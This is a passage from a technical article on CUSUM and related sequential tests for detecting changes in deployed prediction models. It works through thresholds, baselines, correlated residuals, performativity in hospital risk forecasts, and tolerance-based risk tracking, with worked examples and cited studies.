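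The trial's dates could be off because it added each customer to the data on the day they defaulted, or after nine months if they did not. The hospital avoids this timing problem by waiting the full 30 days. If the company was opening more accounts each month, the share of defaults would have risen even with constant risk. The trial also covers only one financial crisis. But in simulations, the score chart did better than error-based methods in every example, including one where the error rate did not change.

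An input shift can cause false alarms, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The mean score stays at zero if the model is correct, but its covariance changes, and T² increases. In the hospital's winter, the variance of the plain residual rises by 48 per cent, and the average T² for that component rises by the same proportion. They recommend looking at the individual charts as well, because these distinguish a shift in the mean from a change in spread. Another solution is to do what a Kalman filter does and predict the covariance from the current inputs. For independent cases, the covariance of the weighted average follows

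Vₜ = λ²·pₜ(1 − pₜ)·xₜxₜᵀ + (1 − λ)²·Vₜ₋₁,

and Vₜ can replace Σ. Neither solution helps if the model is biased for some inputs, because an input shift then moves the mean score too.

A large neural network has too many parameters for this covariance matrix. Zhang and colleagues suggest using only the last layer's parameters, or adding a small constant to the matrix's diagonal so that it has a stable inverse.

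For language models, a simple version needs only the token probabilities from a frozen reference copy. The gradient with respect to the model's raw output for token v is 1 − p(v) if v appears and −p(v) if it does not. This is the actual count minus the expected count, so its mean is zero for every prompt if the model is unchanged. For the model that prefers B to C, the means are +0.15 for B and −0.15 for C, so this residual detects the change that did not show up in the surprise statistic. There are tens of thousands of possible tokens, so the operator would have to group them, for example by script. A count of Thai characters above the expected number would have revealed the serving fault that Karvonen and colleagues describe.

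### Verdicts

| Statistic | Formula | Assumption before a change | Verdict for a deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM of standardised residuals | max(0, C + z − k) | Mean 0, variance 1, no correlation | Carries over with a frozen predictor; rare events need a smaller allowance and their own threshold |
| NIS with chi-square limits | e²/S or νᵀS⁻¹ν | Gaussian residuals, correct variance, no selection by outcome | Does not carry over to single yes-or-no outcomes; works for large batches and for normal scores |
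| CUSUM of squared residuals | max(0, g + (r² − E(r²))/Var(r²) − ν) | Known mean and variance of r² | Carries over for the spread of numerical outcomes; does not for yes-or-no outcomes |
| Running autocorrelation | Average of zₜ·zₜ₋ₖ | White residuals | Does not carry over as an alarm for a fixed model; useful before deployment |
| Generalised likelihood ratio | Largest log-likelihood ratio over size and starting time | Known signature and distribution | Needs repair: the probabilities of the actual outcomes must replace the Gaussian formula |
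| Likelihood-ratio CUSUM | max(0, L + log(f₁/f₀)) | Known distribution, and a specified change | Carries over; the best first choice for yes-or-no outcomes |
| Score vector with T² | (m − s̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(m − s̄) | Model correct for each input, stable covariance | Needs repair: the covariance must follow the inputs; detects changes that cancel in the mean residual |

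## Setting the baseline and the threshold

A CUSUM compares every residual with a baseline, and its false-alarm rate depends on the threshold. Some monitoring tools leave users to pick the threshold by hand. In *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, Cobb and Van Looveren (2022) argue that this makes a detector unusable, because nobody knows how often it will raise false alarms. Repeating an ordinary significance test on a sliding window of recent data doesn't set the false-alarm rate accurately either, because successive windows share nearly all their data. In Cobb and Van Looveren's experiments, the rate was orders of magnitude below the nominal limit, so such a detector misses changes that a correctly set one would find.

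A better procedure has five steps:

1. Collect residuals from a reference period of normal operation, using data that played no part in fitting the predictor. The period should include the usual variation, such as weekends and month-ends.
2. Estimate the mean and standard deviation of these residuals. Subtract the mean from every later residual and divide by the standard deviation.
3. Choose δ, the smallest shift worth catching, in standard deviations.
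4. Set the allowance k to δ/2.
5. Decide how many observations should pass, on average, between false alarms, and find the threshold h that achieves this.

For example, a service that scores 1,000 responses a day, with one acceptable false alarm every ten days, needs an in-control average run length of 10,000. Detecting shifts in both directions takes two sums, each with an in-control average run length of 20,000, because their false-alarm rates add up.

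### From the threshold to the false-alarm rate

For independent normal residuals, the statistician David Siegmund found an accurate approximation to the average run length:

average run length ≈ (exp(−2Db) + 2Db − 1)/(2D²), with D = mean − k and b = h + 1.166.

All quantities are in standard deviations. When D is exactly zero, the formula becomes b².

The formula comes from dividing the CUSUM's path into cycles. Each cycle starts at zero and ends when the sum falls back to zero or passes h. The average run length is the average length of a cycle divided by the probability that a cycle ends in an alarm. Both quantities have simple expressions if the sum stops exactly at zero or at h. In practice it overshoots by about 0.583 standard deviations at each end, so Siegmund added 2 × 0.583 = 1.166 to the threshold.

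With k = 0.5 and h = 5, b is 6.166. Before a change the mean is 0, so D = −0.5 and the formula gives (476.3 − 6.2 − 1)/0.5, or an average of 938 observations between false alarms. After a shift of one standard deviation, D = +0.5 and the average delay is 10.3 observations. A two-sided chart has false alarms twice as often, about every 469 observations, which is close to the computed value of 465 in the first section's table.

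In *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, Chen, Yang and Yao (2018) compared the formula with averages from 10,000 simulated runs per setting. For shifts of up to 1.5 standard deviations, the formula was mostly within 2 per cent of the simulated average. It was less accurate for large shifts. For a shift of 3.5, it gave a delay of 1.50 observations, while the simulated average was 1.73.

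In the same simulations, the time to a false alarm varied widely, with a mean of 198 observations and a standard deviation of about 196. A standard deviation close to the mean is typical of events that are equally likely at any moment. A chart that averages 938 observations to a false alarm therefore has about a 10 per cent chance of one in its first 100 observations, and a 63 per cent chance of one before the 938th.

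### Why rarer false alarms cost so little

Raising h makes false alarms much rarer but lengthens the delay only slightly:

| Average interval between false alarms | h for k = 0.5 | Delay for a shift of 1 | h for k = 0.05 | Delay for a shift of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 938 | 5.00 | 10.3 | 19.3 | 235 |
| 10,000 | 7.35 | 15.0 | 38.9 | 605 |
| 100,000 | 9.65 | 19.6 | 61.1 | 1,046 |
| 1,000,000 | 11.96 | 24.2 | 84.0 | 1,504 |
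| 10,000,000 | 14.26 | 28.9 | 107 | 1,964 |

With k = 0.5, false alarms are more than 10,000 times rarer in the last row than in the first, while the delay is 2.8 times longer. Before a change, the sum drifts downwards by k per observation, and each unit added to the threshold makes a climb to the threshold less likely by a factor of exp(2k), which is 2.7 here. After the change, the sum drifts upwards by k per observation, so each added unit delays detection by only 1/k = 2 observations. The delay therefore grows with the logarithm of the false-alarm interval.

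Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can escape this trade-off. He judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, meaning the least favourable time for the change and the least favourable data before it. For a CUSUM, the worst case is a sum that stands at zero when the change comes. If γ is the required average interval between false alarms, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

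ln γ / K

as γ grows, and the CUSUM achieves it. Here K is the Kullback–Leibler information, the average log-likelihood ratio that one observation contributes after the change. For a normal shift of δ it is δ²/2. Making false alarms ten times rarer thus costs 2.3/K observations, which is 4.6 for a shift of one standard deviation and 460 for a shift of 0.1.

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's criterion, not just when false alarms are very rare. His result and the earlier one for rare false alarms both assume independent observations, known distributions, and a sudden, permanent change. Lorden's worst-case criterion is also pessimistic. *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (Polunchenko and Raghavan, 2017) reviews a milder criterion from Moshe Pollak, which averages over the data before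 the change and takes the worst case only over the change time. The exactly optimal method under Pollak's criterion is unknown. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting times instead of using the largest, is better than the CUSUM for changes that come after a very long time. In the paper's simulations of correlated data, the CUSUM was slightly better under Pollak's criterion, so the choice between the two matters little.

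The best choice of k depends on the size of the shift. If each chart raises a false alarm every 10,000 observations on average, the chart with k = 0.5 takes about 2,800 observations to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations, while the chart with k = 0.05 takes 605. For a shift of one standard deviation, the chart with k = 0.5 is faster, taking 15 observations compared with 42. An operator who cares about both sizes can run both charts, but this may produce up to twice as many false alarms.

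### When the residuals are not normal

For the likelihood-ratio CUSUM with threshold h, the average interval between false alarms is at least exp(h) for any distribution, if the probabilities before the change are right. This bound is simpler than Siegmund's formula, which does not hold for rare yes-or-no outcomes.

If the hospital accepts one false alarm a year, or one in 7,300 patients, the threshold is ln 7,300 = 8.9. If every patient's odds of readmission then double, the chart for R = 2 gains 0.0235 per patient on average. An alarm therefore takes about 380 patients, or 19 days, plus the 30-day wait for outcomes.

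This rule is cautious. For normal residuals with k = 0.5 and h = 5, it guarantees an average of only 148 observations between false alarms, but the actual average is 938. Simulating outcomes from the forecasts gives a lower threshold with the same false-alarm rate. The operator can also recompute the limits from each new forecast, as the next section explains.

If no formula fits, the threshold can be set from the reference data. In *Distribution-Free Cumulative Sum Control Charts Using Bootstrap-Based Control Limits*, Chatterjee and Qiu (2009) found that thresholds designed for normal data can make false alarms much more or much less frequent than intended when the data are skewed or have heavy tails. They instead use the bootstrap, creating many artificial series by drawing at random from the reference data. They run the CUSUM on each series and adjust the thresholds until the average time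 to the first alarm matches the target.

They also use several thresholds, one for each number of observations since the sum was last at zero, because a sum of 4 is more surprising after two observations than after thirty. Beyond some limit, they use a single threshold. Limits between 20 and 50 observations worked well in their simulations.

The number of artificial series matters because run lengths vary so much. An average over 100 runs, the number Chatterjee and Qiu used at each adjustment, has a standard error of about 10 per cent, and reducing it to 1 per cent takes 10,000 runs. Resampling also cannot produce events that never occurred in the reference period, so a few thousand residuals are a poor basis for a threshold meant to give one false alarm in ten million.

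### Small shifts need a precise baseline

A shift of 0.1 standard deviations may be worth catching. If a language model normally refuses 5 per cent of requests, an upward shift of that size raises the rate to 7.2 per cent. On average, the chart with k = 0.05 and h = 38.9 detects the shift after 605 observations and gives one false alarm every 10,000 observations, but only if the baseline mean is right.

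With 400 reference residuals, the standard error of the baseline mean is 1/√400 = 0.05, as large as the allowance. If the estimate is 0.05 too low, every later residual looks 0.05 too high, so D is zero instead of −0.05 and the average interval between false alarms falls to 40.07², or about 1,600 observations. If the estimate is 0.05 too high, the interval rises to about 150,000, but a real shift of 0.1 looks like 0.05 and takes 1,600 observations to detect instead of 605.

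More reference data reduce the problem slowly:

| Reference residuals | Standard error of the mean | False-alarm interval if the mean is one standard error too low |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.05 | 1,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 6,400 |
| 40,000 | 0.005 | 8,000 |
| Mean known exactly | 0 | 10,000 |

A chart designed for large shifts is less sensitive to errors in the baseline. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, an error of 0.05 cuts the interval only from 938 to about 620. But the sensitivity grows with the threshold, because an error of ε in the mean changes the interval by a factor of very roughly exp(−2εb). With h = 14.26, the same error of 0.05 cuts the interval from 10 million to 2.6 million.

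The operator could raise the threshold to allow for error in the baseline. To keep false alarms at one in 10,000 even when the mean is 0.05 too low, the threshold h would have to be 98.8. If the baseline were correct, detecting a shift of 0.1 would then take 1,800 observations instead of 605. Collecting more reference data is usually the better option.

Some residuals do not need an estimated mean. If the reference copy and sampling settings match the deployed model, the token-surprise residual has mean zero by construction. Calibrated forecasts also give residuals with mean zero, but an operator must collect outcomes to confirm the calibration, and the sample sizes in the table apply to that check too. A predictor g(x) fitted to the reference period has its own estimation error, and freezing the predictor makes that error permanent.

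An error in the estimated standard deviation also changes the false alarm rate. If the true value is 5 per cent higher than the estimate, the chart with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has a false alarm every 610 observations instead of every 938. An error of this size is typical when the estimate comes from 200 normal residuals. *Signed Sequential Rank CUSUMs* (2017) describes a chart that avoids estimating the standard deviation by replacing each value with its sign times the rank of its absolute value among all values so far. The same thresholds then work for any distribution that is symmetric around a known centre. This suits many measurement errors, but the residuals of rare yes-or-no outcomes are far from symmetric.

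Even a perfectly estimated overall mean does not prevent false alarms if the bias varies between inputs. In the earlier two-group example, a long stretch of cases from one group has a mean residual of +0.1, so the chart raises an alarm after about 605 cases even though the model has not changed.

### Thresholds for correlated residuals

False alarms become more frequent when neighbouring residuals are positively correlated, because high values cluster, and less frequent when they are negatively correlated. Johnson and Bagshaw concluded in the 1970s that the CUSUM is not robust to such dependence, and proposed a correction to the false-alarm interval for first-order autoregressive series, in which each value equals a fixed fraction φ of the previous one plus independent noise. Polunchenko and Raghavan cite several later studies in which charts designed for independent data gave seriously misleading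 results on autoregressive data.

If φ is 0.2, the long-run variance, which determines how much long sums vary, is (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) = 1.5 times the variance of a single residual. The chart with k = 0.05 and h = 38.9 then gives a false alarm about every 3,300 observations instead of every 10,000.

The operator fits a time-series model that predicts each residual from the previous one, then runs the CUSUM on what is left, rₜ − φ·rₜ₋₁, which is white if the model is right. Polunchenko and Raghavan explain that if φ is known and only the constant term of the series changes, this CUSUM is equivalent to one on independent data. Lorden's optimality result then applies again.

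However, the subtraction also removes part of the signal. If the mean of the original residuals jumps by 0.1, the first whitened value shifts by the full 0.1 but later ones by only 0.08, because the previous residual already contains the fault. This resembles the fading fault signature in a tracking filter, except that the shift here settles above zero. Runger, Willemain and Prabhu studied the average run lengths of CUSUMs on such residuals in 1995. *A New Process Control Chart for Monitoring Short-Range Serially Correlated Data* warns that the method becomes unstable when the model's order or the assumption of normality is wrong, as often happens in practice.

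One method keeps the original residuals and corrects the threshold using their long-run variance, which is the sum of their covariances at all lags. The operator divides k and h by the square root of this variance before using Siegmund's formula. *Monitoring autocorrelated processes using a distribution-free tabular CUSUM chart* (Lee, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2009) estimates both the ordinary and the long-run variance from training data, and its method needs neither a time-series model nor normal data. *Run Length Properties of the CUSUM and EWMA Schemes* (Han and Tsung, 2009) derives approximate run lengths for stationary linear processes, a broad class that includes autoregressive series.

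The correction works best when the correlation fades much faster than the chart reacts. In the two-group example, where runs last 200 cases on average, the correction predicts a false alarm in under 1,000 cases. A calculation that models the runs directly gives roughly 2,200, so the corrected threshold would be higher than necessary.

In batching, the operator averages blocks of consecutive residuals and treats each average as one observation. With φ = 0.2 and batches of 20, the correlation between neighbouring averages is only 0.011. Averages are also closer to normally distributed, which helps with yes-or-no outcomes. But even a very large shift goes unnoticed until the batch is complete.

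**The block bootstrap** works like the bootstrap of Chatterjee and Qiu, but draws whole blocks of consecutive residuals instead of single ones, so the artificial series keep most of the correlation. The blocks must be long compared with the time over which residuals are correlated, because each join between blocks breaks the correlation.

The remedies can be compared for φ = 0.2, a false-alarm interval of 10,000 and a lasting shift of 0.1 in the original residuals, using Siegmund's approximation:

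| Method | k | h | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction (false alarm every 3,300) | 0.05 | 38.9 | 530 |
| Time-series model, standardised | 0.041 | 43.4 | 800 |
| Long-run variance, original residuals | 0.05 | 53.1 | 800 |
| Batches of 20, standardised | 0.18 | 8.7 batches' standard deviations | 790 |
| Block bootstrap, original residuals | 0.05 | From simulation, probably near 53 | About 800 |

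The delays agree because all four remedies have the same signal-to-noise ratio. Whitening leaves a shift of 0.08 in values with a standard deviation of 0.98, while the long-run correction leaves the shift at 0.1 but puts the noise at 1.22, and both ratios are 0.082. For small lasting shifts, the operator can therefore choose the remedy whose assumptions are easiest to check. Batching with the long-run variance is simple and needs no model, but a time-series model reacts faster to large jumps.

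The most thorough practical example of the block bootstrap is *Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (Mathieu, Lefèvre and colleagues, 2021), which monitors daily sunspot counts recorded by 278 stations between 1981 and 2019. About 70 per cent of the values were missing, the errors were not normal, and the counts were correlated over time because a sunspot can last for months. There was also no list of reliable stations from which to build a baseline.

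They first divided each station's counts by the median over all stations, which removed most of the Sun's own variation. They then used a clustering algorithm to find the most stable stations. From these stations' data they took the mean and variance for standardising all the series, and the blocks for setting the threshold. The resulting CUSUM detected the major deviations that experts had recently identified by hand and many that nobody had noticed, including small, persistent shifts.

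The chosen stations also had small irregularities. Mathieu and colleagues deliberately kept these in the design, because a threshold based on perfect data would have made the chart too sensitive. They did remove values more than one standard deviation from the average across stations. This would be risky with normally distributed residuals, because it would reduce their estimated standard deviation to 0.54 of its true value. An operator should exclude known incidents from the reference period but keep the ordinary outliers.

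A company that runs one model in many regions could use the same approach by comparing each region with the median. This would detect a fault in a single region's software but miss a change to the model's weights in every region at once, because the median would move too.

None of these methods corrects an error in the baseline mean. A bootstrap from the reference data treats the average of those data as the true mean, so it sets the threshold as if the baseline were exactly right.

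### Frozen and updated baselines

Researchers who study concept shifts in machine learning often use the Page–Hinkley test. It keeps a plain running sum of the values minus the baseline and the allowance, and raises an alarm when this sum is more than h above its lowest point so far. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* that this is mathematically the same as Page's CUSUM. In the first section's example of eight residuals, the plain sum falls to −1.7 at the second residual and reaches 3.5 at the eighth. The difference is 5.2, the same value the CUSUM reached.

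Quality engineers set the baseline to a target value or an estimate from a reference period. According to Franck and colleagues, most researchers studying concept shifts instead use the average of all observations so far, including the current one, and say little about the variability of the data. These researchers also often state that the CUSUM test requires normal data, although statisticians have developed versions for many other distributions.

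A running average gradually absorbs the change the test should detect. Suppose a lasting shift of δ comes after n quiet observations. After another t observations, the average has moved by δt/(n + t), so a new value exceeds it by only δn/(n + t). Once t is greater than n, this excess is less than the allowance of δ/2, and the sum tends to fall. If a shift of 0.1 comes after 1,000 quiet observations, the expected path of the sum peaks at about 19, half of the threshold of 38.9. The expected path reaches the threshold only if the shift comes after about 2,000 quiet observations or more, though noise may still cause an alarm in either case.

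Self-starting charts also estimate the baseline as they run, but compare each value only with the observations before it. Franck and colleagues consider this more reasonable. Including the current value in the average multiplies its deviation by 1 − 1/n, a reduction of 10 per cent at the tenth observation and negligible later. Self-starting charts are useful just after launch, when no reference period exists. Like the running average, they absorb a lasting shift into the baseline, so the operator should freeze the baseline once enough data are available.

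Slow drift shows the difference most clearly. Suppose the mean residual rises steadily from the start by 0.00005 standard deviations per observation, or half a standard deviation over 10,000. With k = 0.05 and h = 38.9, the results depend on the baseline:

| Baseline | What happens to the drift | Observation at which the expected path crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | All of it stays in the residuals | About 2,250 |
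| Average of all observations | Half of it stays | About 3,800 |
| Exponentially weighted average, weight 0.001 on the newest value | The residual levels off at 0.00005/0.001 = 0.05 | Never |

The last baseline trails the drift by a constant 0.05. This equals the allowance, so the sum has no upward trend, as with the drifting sensor in the previous section. Some Page–Hinkley software includes a forgetting factor, which one package sets to 0.9999 by default, but Franck and colleagues find it unclear how to use the factor. If it is applied to the average, a factor of 0.9999 corresponds to a weight of 0.0001, which would hide drifts up to a tenth as fast as the one in the table.

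Some systems have to keep learning, such as the flying robot with an arm that Yadav, Ujjawal and colleagues (2026) built in *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime-Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation*. The robot's movements change whenever it picks up or drops a load. A frozen neural network summarises the recent motion, and a small linear decoder, which learns during flight, turns the summary into a prediction. When the predictions stop fitting, the software increases the decoder's uncertainty so that it learns faster.

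If the detector used this same decoder, the software's response to an alarm would soon suppress the alarm. An innovation of 3 with a predicted variance of 1 has an NIS of 9, but if the software raises the predicted variance to 4 after an alarm, the same innovation has an NIS of 2.25. Yadav and colleagues therefore run a second decoder for detection. It starts from the same values and learns from the same data, but never receives the extra uncertainty. An alarm also requires several measurements to exceed their thresholds together, which reduces false alarms from single faulty readings. The thresholds come from normal flights, not from a theoretical distribution.

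The second decoder still learns, so it would slowly absorb a lasting change. This matters little for a robot that only needs to adapt quickly to a new load. An operator who wants to know whether a deployed model has changed should keep one predictor completely frozen for the monitor, while another continues to learn for the product. If some variation is regular and harmless, such as a weekly cycle, the frozen predictor can take the day of the week as an input, so the baseline does not need to move.

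### Restarting after an alarm

The response to an alarm depends on its cause. If the operator finds no fault, they reset the sum to zero and leave the baseline unchanged. The time to the next alarm then helps distinguish a real shift from a false alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a real shift of one standard deviation would set off another alarm after about 10 observations, while the average wait for a false alarm is 938. For the chart with k = 0.05, if nothing has changed and the baseline is right, the chance of a second alarm within 605 observations is about 6 per cent.

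If the operator repairs a fault, the old baseline also remains valid, but the repair may have failed. The operator can check this faster by starting the sum at h/2 instead of zero, which is known as a head start. With h = 5, a head start shortens the average detection delay from 10 observations to about 6 for a shift of one standard deviation, and reduces the average time to a false alarm by only a few per cent.

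An accepted change, such as an approved new model version, requires a new reference period. That period should exclude the data that led to the alarm, because they triggered it by being high. If a sum with k = 0.5 climbs from zero past 5 in ten observations, the ten residuals average more than 1.0, even if the alarm is false and the true mean is zero.

At 1,000 scored responses a day, collecting the 40,000 residuals needed to set a new baseline for a chart with k = 0.05 takes 40 days. The operator can start with a larger allowance, which tolerates a rough baseline, and reduce it as data accumulate. Keeping the old frozen baseline on a second chart guards against slow drift across versions, where each version is only slightly worse than the last and each restart makes the lower performance the new baseline.

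Resetting the sum without an alarm can hide a small, lasting shift. If a monitoring program resets the sum to zero every night and the service scores 200 responses a day, a shift of 0.1 adds only about 10 to the sum before each reset. The threshold is 38.9, so the chart will rarely detect the shift, however long it lasts. The program should save the sum at the end of each day and continue from it the next morning.

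## Telling harmless input changes from harmful ones

A correctly set threshold limits false alarms while nothing changes. But a deployed model's inputs change all the time, often harmlessly, and an operator who has to investigate every change will soon ignore the alarms. The monitor's null hypothesis, the assumption it tests against the data, determines which changes justify an alarm. If the null hypothesis is that new data have the same distribution as old data, every input shift justifies one. The four designs below use null hypotheses that allow at least some input shifts.

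### Limits that follow the forecasts

The calibration CUSUM of Franck and colleagues protects the null hypothesis that each event happens with the probability the model gave it. It is a likelihood-ratio CUSUM, and its alternative hypothesis is that the true probability is

g(p) = δpᵞ/(δpᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ).

This raises the odds p/(1 − p) to the power γ and multiplies the result by δ. When γ = 1, it is the earlier chart for odds that change by a factor R, with δ in place of R. A γ below 1 describes overconfident forecasts. For example, with δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, a forecast of 90 per cent has odds of 9, which become 3, or 75 per cent. The sum changes by ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18 if the event happens and by ln(0.25/0.1) = +0.92 if it does not.

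A fixed threshold would give the wrong false-alarm rate whenever the mix of forecasts changed. In the hospital's winter, when half the patients are high-risk instead of a fifth, each patient moves the sum more on average. The chart for doubled odds would then raise roughly 40 per cent more false alarms per patient, even with perfect forecasts. Siegmund's formula cannot correct this, because it assumes that the residuals keep the same normal distribution. Franck and colleagues instead recompute the limit at every step:

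1. Simulate several thousand sets of outcomes from the forecasts for the cases that have just arrived.
2. Compute the log-likelihood ratio for each simulated set. Add it to a sum drawn at random from the simulated sums that stayed below the previous limit, and reset negative totals to zero.
3. Set the new limit so that a fraction α of the simulated sums exceed it.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum for the real outcomes exceeds the limit.

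While the null hypothesis holds, the chance of a false alarm at each step is α regardless of the inputs, so the average run length is 1/α. In simulations with α = 0.005, the average ranged from 205 to 234 steps, close to the nominal 200. Franck and colleagues attribute the difference to the discreteness of yes-or-no outcomes.

When the true odds were twice the forecast odds, the alarm came after an average of 37 steps with one case per step and 20 steps with three. Detection therefore took more cases with the larger batches (60 rather than 37), partly because one false alarm per 200 steps then means one per 600 cases, which is a stricter limit. These delays are optimistic because each chart was tuned to the exact change simulated.

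Franck and colleagues also tested the chart on CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures of vehicles and animals. They trained a neural network to tell the two apart, but left out all birds and planes. Such networks tend to be overconfident, so the researchers recalibrated the scores with g before monitoring. For a version trained on all the pictures, the fitted correction turns a raw score of 99 per cent into a probability of about 66 per cent. The chart raised no alarm during 8,000 pictures without birds or planes, but raised one after 47 birds and planes had arrived.

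This was by definition an input shift, because a plane had always been a vehicle and the relation between pictures and correct answers had not changed. The alarm was still right, because the network had never learned what birds and planes look like. Its bias b(x) was therefore not zero for them, and its probabilities would have misled anyone who relied on them. An input shift is harmless only if the forecasts remain right for the new inputs, which is the null hypothesis this chart tests.

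The test was easier than real monitoring. The recalibration used the same 8,000 pictures that the chart then monitored, which made a false alarm unlikely. All the later pictures showed birds or planes, whereas in practice new kinds of object would probably arrive among familiar ones and take longer to detect. Detection also depended on the alternative each chart tested. Charts for overconfident forecasts (γ = 0.5) and for forecasts that were too low (δ = 2) detected the change, but charts for the opposite errors did not. An operator who does not know which errors are likely needs several charts, with a stricter α for each.

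### When forecasts change the outcomes

The calibration CUSUM assumes that a forecast does not affect its own outcome. In a hospital it often does, for example when nurses visit patients whose forecast risk is high and so lower that risk. Researchers call this effect performativity.

Monitoring only untreated patients is a simple remedy, but the mix of risks among them depends on how much the staff trust the forecasts. Suppose 100 patients go home, 80 with a 5 per cent risk of readmission and 20 with a 20 per cent risk. If nurses visit half of the high-risk patients, the readmission rate among the unvisited is 6.7 per cent. If they trust the forecasts more and visit 90 per cent, the rate falls to 5.4 per cent, although nobody's risk without a visit has changed.

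Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, solve this by comparing patients with the same forecast. The null hypothesis is that, at every forecast level, the risk without treatment stays as it was in the reference period. In the example, the unvisited patients with a 20 per cent forecast still have a 20 per cent risk, however few of them remain. Using only untreated patients is valid under either of two conditions:

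- Among patients with the same forecast, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. This is true if nurses decide from the forecast alone. If they also use other recorded facts, such as age, the monitor has to compare patients who match on those facts too.
- Nurses use unrecorded information, but the resulting bias stays constant. For example, they might notice frail patients and visit them first, so that the unvisited patients with a 20 per cent forecast have a risk of 15 per cent. If the five-point gap persists, a later rise of ten points still shows up as ten points.

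The chart works with score vectors, like that of Zhang and colleagues. For each untreated patient it uses (y − p̂)·z, where z contains the forecast and a constant, and p̂ is the risk estimated from earlier untreated patients with a logistic regression on z. Since the date of a change is unknown, the statistic is the largest total over all possible starting dates:

C(t) = max over s of ‖Σ (yᵢ − p̂ᵢ)·zᵢ‖, with the sum running from s to t.

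The double bars mean that the absolute values of the components are added. The limit comes from simulated outcomes, as with the calibration CUSUM, but the simulation also allows for errors in the estimated baseline. The operator chooses the length of the monitoring period and an acceptable chance of any false alarm within it. The limits are set to spread this chance over the period. For example, if the period is 1,000 patients and the chance is 10 per cent, each 100 patients would account for one percentage point.

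In a simulation where clinicians began to rely more on the model, a CUSUM on the overall error rate raised far too many false alarms, while the score-based chart kept to its intended false-alarm rate. With small reference samples, however, the score-based chart also raised too many false alarms. Its baseline estimate is also a weakness, because it is continually updated with data from new patients and a lasting change gradually becomes part of the baseline.

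Greater trust can also slow detection. Suppose 20 patients go home each day and four of them have a high forecast. If nurses visit 90 per cent of those four, the chart gains one unvisited high-risk patient every two and a half days, and collecting 60 takes five months instead of the 15 days it would take with no visits. A common alternative is to weight each untreated patient by the inverse of the chance of going untreated, which is 10 here. In the simulation with the highest trust, a CUSUM with such weights never detected the change, even though the weights were calculated from the true chances. When the risk changed for low-risk patients as well, trust made little difference to the score-based chart.

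Feng and colleagues applied their chart to a model that predicts nausea after surgery, using data from 2,434 patients at one hospital. Monitoring began in December 2019 with a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm over the whole period, and the chart raised an alarm in late 2020. By then, the anaesthesia department had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed the kinds of patients having surgery and their health. The alarm did not indicate which of these changes had caused it. The change in drug use may also have altered which patients went untreated. If so, both conditions may have failed.

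Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024), in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, compare six CUSUM designs for a model that predicts readmission within 30 days. The model gives separate forecasts with and without a follow-up appointment, so patients who had an appointment count too. Three criteria each come in a version for ordinary records and one for data in which the hospital assigns appointments partly at random:

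- the share of the model's positive and negative predictions that are correct;
- the same shares within chosen groups of patients;
- a residual that shows whether forecasts are too extreme.

For forecasts below 50 per cent, the last criterion adds up y − p − τ, where τ is a tolerance. For forecasts above 50 per cent, it adds up p − y − τ. With a forecast of 20 per cent and a tolerance of two percentage points, each patient who is readmitted adds 0.78 to the sum, and each patient who is not subtracts 0.22. The average change per patient is −0.02 if the forecast is right, and it becomes positive only when the true risk exceeds 22 per cent. The tolerance therefore has the same role as the allowance in Page's CUSUM.

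In the simulations, designs using this residual were consistently the best at detecting changes among those that accounted for the effect of treatment. They need no weights, so they still work when nearly all high-risk patients get an appointment. Random assignment helped only when it produced more data on the treatment whose risks had changed. But because the residual is sensitive, it can also raise an alarm over a small group of patients whose forecasts were wrong from the start.

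### Alarms only above a tolerance

Some operators care only about how often the model is wrong. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, protect the null hypothesis

risk in deployment ≤ risk in the reference period + tolerance,

where the risk is the average of any bounded loss, such as the error rate. They compute an upper confidence bound on the risk from labelled reference data. As each new label arrives, they update a lower confidence bound on the risk in deployment, and raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

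An ordinary confidence bound would not work here, because it is valid only for a single check at a sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long the operator watches. The simplest kind divides the permitted error among all future checks. For example, if the check after t cases gets the share 6/(π²t²), the shares add up to 1. With a total error of 5 per cent, this gives the lower bound

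average loss − √(ln(π²t²/0.3)/(2t)),

for losses between 0 and 1. Suppose the reference error rate is 10 per cent, its upper bound is 12.5 per cent and the tolerance is five points. An alarm then requires a lower bound above 17.5 per cent. If the error rate is 25 per cent from the start of deployment, this takes about 1,600 labelled cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that take the variance of the losses into account and need fewer cases.

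Their tightest bounds for small samples come from a betting method, which assumes that losses in deployment are independent and have the same mean. Another bound requires only independence, so the risk may drift, and the test then applies to the running risk, the average risk since monitoring began. If an infection spreads through a ward and causes errors in clusters, the losses are not independent and neither bound's assumptions hold.

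The running risk also responds slowly to late changes. If the error rate rises from 10 to 25 per cent after 9,000 cases, the running average reaches 17.5 per cent only after another 9,000. A method described by Podkopaev and Ramdas avoids this delay by starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any test does. If each test has a probability δ of ever raising a false alarm, the average run length of the combined tests before a false alarm is at least 1/δ observations.

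They tested the method on handwritten digits that they had blurred, shifted sideways or overlaid with a zigzag line, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Only the shifted digits consistently set off the alarm. People would find these the easiest to read, but the network made far more errors on them. In a test with photographs, the model returned a set of possible labels meant to contain the right one 90 per cent of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog consistently set off the alarm. The size of an input change and its effect on a human viewer are therefore both poor guides to its harm.

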